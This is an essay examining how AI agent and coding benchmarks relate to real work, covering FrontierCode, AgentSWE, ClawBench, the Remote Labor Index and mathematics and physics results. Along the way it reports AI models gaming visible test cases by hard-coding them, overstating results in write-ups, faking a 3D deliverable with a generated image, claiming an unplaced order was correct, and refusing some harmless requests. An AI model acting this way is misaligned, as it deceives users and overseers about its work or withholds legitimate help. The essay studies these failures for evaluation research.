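If incomplete graders are the problem, a benchmark can include more of what reviewers look for. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released one in June 2026. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser signs of quality:

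Score = 0 if the solution fails any blocker

Score = weighted share of all requirements met, otherwise

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't detect the fault. Limits on the files and lines an agent may change catch needless edits, and a language model judges style and design. When a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, another model adapts the tests to the solution, which avoids the rigidity that made parts of SWE-bench Pro unfair.

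In one task, the agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had listed correct use of the function as a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

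Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results at launch, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Version 1.1 then gave a score of zero to runs in which the model had consulted sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on October 27, 2026, describes a harder version. Compared with version 1.1, it has 43 percent more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67 percent more files on average. The table shows each model's score at its best reasoning setting, in percent.

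| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

Less than 11 points separated the eight models on version 1.1, compared with almost 28 on version 2.0. The two leaders scored about 10 points lower on version 2.0, and the others scored 19 to 27 points lower. One possible reason is that the new version emphasizes thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a similar part. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench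 4.0 task whose instructions list the cases to handle, the features to leave out and the speed that the hidden test requires. But the tasks in version 2.0 are also larger, so the scores don't show whether thoroughness or size widened the gap.

A score of 45.5 percent doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of the solutions. No solution can score more than 100 percent, so if all tasks count equally, Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocker in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts. If it met 90 percent of the weighted requirements whenever it passed the blockers, it would have passed them in about 51 percent:

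0.51 × 0.90 ≈ 0.46

The standard is also stricter than the projects' own practice. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition often found subtle faults in the original changes when it audited them. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches they saw, so even competent programmers might score well below 100 percent on FrontierCode. The launch post gives no human score.

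FrontierCode supports the view that ordinary graders miss much of what reviewers want, but it can't show why models fail to provide it. To find out, a lab could train a model using similar rubrics. If maintainers of unrelated projects then accepted more of the model's code, that would be good evidence that training on tests alone had limited it. If only the FrontierCode score rose, the model's skills would still be narrow, but shaped to a better benchmark.

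### Building for the examples

An agent can also overfit during a single job. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having coding agents build or improve other AI agents. In ten tasks, the coding agent builds a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written description. In another ten, it adds features to an existing agent, and in the last five, it tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score.

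For the creation and editing tasks, the builder receives the full requirements and two example cases. It can submit versions of its program, see how they score on the examples and revise them within a fixed budget. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it on six unseen cases, which also test stated requirements that the examples don't cover. A program that fails to start or produces no usable output scores zero, and a language model grades the rest against a rubric.

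In 11 of the 50 creation runs, the builder finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the resulting programs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One builder had hard-coded the handling of its two examples.

Overfitting doesn't explain all of that drop. The unseen cases cover more of the requirements, so a builder that left work unfinished could also score badly on them. Of 270 test runs that the researchers traced across the creation tasks, 157 failed the basic checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten creation tasks with two and a half times as much time per case, no program reached the time limit, but the average score was still 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

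The benchmark-improvement tasks give a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The versions the builders chose gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and wrote instructions for the categories in the visible cases. Its score rose by 59.4 points on those cases and fell by 15.1 on the unseen ones.

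These results resemble what happened with Luu's regex engine, which became very fast on the tests its builder could see and very slow on others. A model that has learned to treat passing a check as the whole job might also produce such results. But coding environments like SWE-bench already hide the tests from the model, so a solution that works only on visible examples should usually earn no reward there. Training in these environments should therefore discourage a model from fitting its code to visible examples, unless it learns to guess what the hidden tests check and ignores everything else.

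Wang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training, so their study provides only suggestive evidence about the effects of training. Builders received feedback only on the visible cases, which may have encouraged overfitting. But in eight of ten editing runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the final program still violated a requirement that the feedback had identified as violated, so missing information wasn't the only problem.

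The low scores also may not hold for all current models. The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model, but no Claude or GPT-6 series models. Results varied greatly between attempts too. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same extension to a tutoring agent three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

### Twice as many changes at one company

Given this evidence, companies that use coding agents heavily might accumulate bad code or throw much of it away. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

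Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes made after merging. The added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12 percent on adoption and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound, not a typical outcome.

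The gain didn't clearly increase after any of three major model releases during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The company's records don't show which model a developer was using or when anyone switched, so this is only weak evidence that better benchmark scores added little to everyday work.

The flat rate of reversals and METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches can both be true, because METR tested first attempts from agents working alone, while the company's developers could correct the code before anyone merged it. The company may also have accepted code that METR's maintainers would have sent back. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A reversal happens only when someone notices a serious fault,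 so the reversal rate doesn't capture clumsy code that works. Such code might cause problems years later, when someone has to change it.

### Why releases rose less

The company's results suggest that review can become a bottleneck, although merged changes still nearly doubled. The drop is much larger closer to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when private use of AI was less common. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

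| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. As a simplified, one-stage version, suppose code and human effort have equal weight. Let c be the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, each relative to its starting level:

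Output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26 percent. If human effort also doubled, output would rise to about 2.3 times its starting level.

This is the strongest evidence here for bottlenecks in the organization, but other explanations are possible. Developers could be releasing software on the same schedule as before and including more improvements in each version. Poor code would also lead to many commits and few releases, because people would have to repair or abandon it. Demirer and colleagues can't measure quality directly. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They say either the additional apps were poor or users needed more time to discover them,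 and they can't tell which from their data.

Code quality also affects how severe the review bottleneck is. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week, and a good change takes one hour to review while a change that needs correction takes three. If half the changes need correction, the average review takes two hours and the reviewer can finish 10 a week. If none do, the reviewer can finish 20. These totals stay the same even if an agent writes 100 changes a week, but better code from the agent can raise the total from 10 to 20. A company could therefore see its reviewers as the bottleneck when part of the problem is how much of its models' code needs correction.

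## New problems solved and ordinary work failed

Outside software, models' results are even more uneven. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. That July, the best agent tested on real freelance projects finished fewer than one in six to a professional standard. It would be very hard to explain the proof if training taught models only to pass familiar tests, or the freelance results if it gave them broad ability.

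### Problems with no known answer

In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians were shocked, but as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the result didn't show that models could do research. A model can't memorize the answer to an open problem, because nobody knows it yet.

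*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mainly settling conjectures by finding counterexamples.

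These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. OpenAI counts 63 percent of them as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases, and 42 percent come with a complete proof in Lean. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on 9.3 percent and a full solution on just under 6 percent. That would be a very low score on a benchmark made of the same problems. The low rate does little harm in mathematics, because people can discard the failures and a theorem needs to be proved only once.

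Leaked answers can't explain these results, but training on problems of the same form might. An open conjecture meets the requirements for training with automatic checking because it has an exact statement and a program can verify a proof of it. A model skilled only in checkable subjects could therefore produce all these results.

These results do count against the narrowest form of the critique. Karpathy described benchmarks as occupying "little pockets", with training environments built next to them. If practice on mathematics problems with known answers can lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it teaches skills that extend far beyond the pocket around any mathematics benchmark. However, the companies haven't disclosed how they trained their internal models, and they may have trained them on research problems too.

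### Fifty calculations in physics

A similar test in theoretical physics has a known success rate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A program can check each answer, but nobody could easily guess it, and a world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, solved 27.

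Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer no longer helped. One problem changed a published calculation from five dimensions to four. A solver had to adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. The work took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

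Memory still helped the models. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, yet without web search GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 again solved 46. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the literature. That is different from memorizing the answers, and physicists also rely on what they have read.

Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that the solutions leaked. But when the experts checked several GPT-6 Astra answers that had looked wrong, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. A model repeating leaked solutions would probably have repeated those mistakes.

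Chandra and colleagues ask why agents that calculate so well have not made a notable breakthrough in physics. They answer that a calculation with a checkable result comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a worthwhile question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and they often propose problems that focus on uninteresting details.

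Grading the argument as well as the answer may also lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to grade derivations in theoretical physics. Five models got 49 to 68 percent of problems entirely right when reproducing published results, and 19 to 74 percent when the conditions were changed and they had no tools. Tools helped most of the models with the changed problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two tests used different problems, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the grading alone.

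### Shopping on live websites

Everyday online errands require much less knowledge than physics. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 such errands, including buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The agents worked on 144 live websites and had to submit something in each task. Earlier tests of web agents mostly used copies of websites or only required agents to find information.

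A person first completes each task and identifies the final request that would place the order or send the application. When an agent sends that request, the testing software records and blocks it before it reaches the site. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 93 percent of one model's runs and 85 percent of another's.

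Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on ClawBench, 33.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5 percent. People had completed all 153 tasks, but the team had left out any that required, for example, a code sent to a phone. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *33%！* (2026) that leading models score 65 to 75 percent on older web tests, and that all eight models failed the same 68 ClawBench tasks.

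Agents often stopped just before finishing a task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product in a cosmetics shop, put it in the cart, went to the checkout and stopped halfway through typing the street address. GPT-5.4 put a burger in a cart and said the order was correct, but never placed it. Some of this may be caution, since developers have good reason to make models hesitate before spending a user's money. Yuxuan Zhang and colleagues also found that models refused some harmless requests.

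Some of the failures occurred because websites blocked visitors that behaved like machines. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. The ClawBench score is therefore a fair estimate of what a user would have got from these agents, but it probably underestimates their skill. All eight models are also now several generations old.

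### Online trade and the cost of one mistake

RealReplicaBench, from an Alibaba team that makes an agent for online traders, uses simulated websites to avoid blocked ones. In *说一个反常识的真相* ("A counterintuitive truth"), the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 writes that the team reduced about 1.6 million user conversations to 200,000 workflows, then to about 2,000 valuable ones, and then to 107 tasks that it could reproduce and grade clearly.

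In one task, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The requirements for an order of laptop stands changed over ten scattered messages, and the agent has to work out the current ones. It must then find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, some of which have confusingly similar names. It must also flag three suspicious emails that ask for payments to go to a new bank account, draft a reply, set up a meeting and write a summary. The grader makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and the agent fails the task if it gets any of them wrong.

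Claude Opus 5 passed 65 of the 107 tasks, or 60.75 percent. Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third place with 49.53 percent. Strict grading makes small differences in reliability look large. Suppose that every task had 23 groups of checks and that an agent passed each group independently with probability q. Its score would be:

Score = q²³

A score of 60.75 percent then requires q to be about 97.9 percent, and 49.53 percent requires about 97.0 percent. In this simplified model, an agent that fails about half its tasks still meets about 97 percent of the individual requirements.

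Larger software projects show a similar pattern. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents build 17 web products through a long series of requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the individual test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of attempts. Even a very low rate of independent errors would spoil many products. If each test plan had a 2 percent chance of failing, a product with the average 32 plans would pass them all only about 52 percent of the time (0.98³²).

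All-or-nothing grading suits this kind of work, because an order with the wrong bank details is a failed order. The cost of failure also helps explain why models can be so valuable in mathematics and disappointing elsewhere. Let s be the chance that an agent completes a job, v the value of a completed job and h the harm from a failure that nobody catches. The average value of a job is then:

s × v − (1 − s) × h

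The agent is worth using unsupervised only if the harm from an uncaught failure, divided by the value of a success, is less than s/(1 − s), where s is the success rate. At a success rate of 60.75 percent, the harm must be less than about 1.55 times the value of a success. At 9.3 percent, it must be less than about a tenth of that value. In mathematics, though, people can check a proof before relying on it, so a failed attempt wastes little more than the computing.

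### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests the most varied work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects where they judge its work at least as good.

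The highest score was 2.5 percent when the index came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Human performance on this measure is probably well below 100 percent, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human patches.

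The models were no less successful at jobs that take a professional longer. They finished some work, such as digital art or coding, in minutes when a person would need hours, but couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. The Center sees this as evidence of a jagged profile of abilities. In programming, by contrast, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models.

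Scores are much higher on office work with clear instructions. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take hours, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent. Mercor sells training data and has made the benchmark's data public, so developers could easily practice for the test, though that doesn't show that any did.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. They expect models that improve on all three to also become more useful in practice. But they think even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Grading is also difficult, and OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less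 often than experts agree with one another.

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), agents had to gather context and meet the standards Epoch expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the best models on a general scale can still fall short of what a particular employer needs.

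| Test | Work | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Physics calculations | 98% | GPT-6 Astra |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, October | Research and design | 65% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| RealReplicaBench | Online trade | 60.75% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ClawBench | Tasks on live websites | 33.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
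| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |

The rows differ in how the work was graded and how old the models were, so their order is only a rough guide to which work is hardest for AI.

### Repeated games and a new training method

A new employee who does badly at first usually improves with practice. Epoch AI used EBR-bench to test whether AI models do too, by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. As of July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience.

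Learning from one game to the next after release is a different ability from learning during reinforcement learning. A released model normally has fixed weights, so it can carry lessons between games only through its notes or a record of earlier play. A model could therefore improve greatly over thousands of games in training but learn almost nothing from ten games afterwards.

Epoch AI also tested models on original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. For example, if the human method raised a score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would raise it to 53 and 50.4. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

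Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one. Any test of this kind will stop measuring invention once models have read about the discovery.

AI has solved famous open problems, so a general inability to find anything new can't explain the failure. Feedback may explain part of the difference. An agent can test many steps of a proof quickly, but it has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether a training method works. That expense also makes it hard to train models on such research. If one attempt cost $3,000, the eight attempts that Xi and colleagues used per task would cost $24,000, ten times the usual computing cost per task that Barber and Denain cite.

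### What could produce this pattern

Training on environments copied from tests would explain why agents do much better on imitation websites than on live ones. ClawBench is the best evidence here for this part of the critique, since ordering a meal is no harder to understand than the tasks in older web tests. But anti-bot defenses and refusals also contribute to the difference in scores, so it can't be used to estimate how narrow the training was. This explanation also doesn't account for the mathematics results, unless skills learned from test-like problems can extend to very different and much harder ones.

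The freelance results fit better with the view that labs can't train on work they can't simulate or grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. At least 65 percent of the work that the judge accepted must therefore have been work that people rejected:

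(17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9 ≈ 0.65

In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. If a lab used such an agent as a verifier, training could easily teach AI models to fake more pictures. Better training for this work would require either better automated judges or a lot of human grading.

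Online trade fits this explanation less well. RealReplicaBench already simulates the software and checks the results automatically, so a lab could use similar tasks for training. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an entire online business using a year of records on 98,843 products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace, though past sales can't fully show how customers would respond to decisions nobody made. If scores on online trade stay low after labs train on environments like these, simulation can't be the main obstacle. If scores rise quickly, the low scores probably came from a lack of practice, as the view that labs buy skills one at a time would predict.

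Models may also fail at ordinary work because they lack context. A physics problem in TheoPhysEval may be very hard to understand, but everything specific to it is in the question or the scientific literature. The purchasing manager's requirements are spread over ten emails, and an employee at Epoch AI knows things about the organization that may not be written down anywhere. If missing context is the problem, better tools for finding information might help without any new training. When the Alibaba team ran RealReplicaBench in its own harness, the number of models that passed more than half the tasks rose from two to six. The team designed this harness for online trade, so it may also have given the models a better way of working.

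All these problems become more serious if models don't learn on the job. An agent that remembered a customer's corrections could make up for narrow training, and one that learned how an office works would need less explanation. EBR-bench uses a board game, which has fixed rules and is easy to simulate and score, so neither poor simulation nor missing office knowledge can explain why models fail to improve at it. But the result doesn't explain why they played as they did in the first game, which could still depend on which training environments the labs chose.

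These causes can act together, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Hong and colleagues similarly give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work. They say that benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, that many cover only easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark.

### Which results get noticed

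The contrast between AI models' success in mathematics and their failure at everyday tasks is probably sharper in public discussion than in reality. Tests that models fail attract attention, and a test on which every leading model scores 95 percent is of little use for ranking them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes its test as a true frontier-level benchmark because the best model scores only 12 percent. The test covers domains such as chip design and materials science, so the score is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary work.

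Suppose there are 20 equally good tests of ordinary work, and the best model's scores on them are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 percent. The average score is 52.5 percent, but if people hear only about the tests with scores below 40, the average of those is 20 percent. In mathematics, people hear mostly about the successes. OpenAI's 372 results made news, while few people heard about the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

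This objection applies less to some of these tests. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve, and the Alibaba team chose tasks for their commercial value and because it could grade them. The low scores on RealReplicaBench therefore don't come from a deliberate search for tasks that models fail, though the benchmark may have attracted attention because its scores were low.

Scores have also risen so quickly that reports of striking failures can soon be out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in about eight months. On the public products in ViBench 2.0, one model family's score rose from 3 to 53 percent over three releases, while the cost of each attempt fell by more than half. Hong and colleagues recall that AI failed every task when an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own work in February 2026.

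The rise on the Remote Labor Index is hard to attribute to narrow practice, because the projects are varied and people judge the results. But besides testing new models in the latest round, the Center for AI Safety improved the harness and had a second agent criticize the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The center allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other two models up to $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run. Some of the gain may have come from better supervision, which an employer could also provide.
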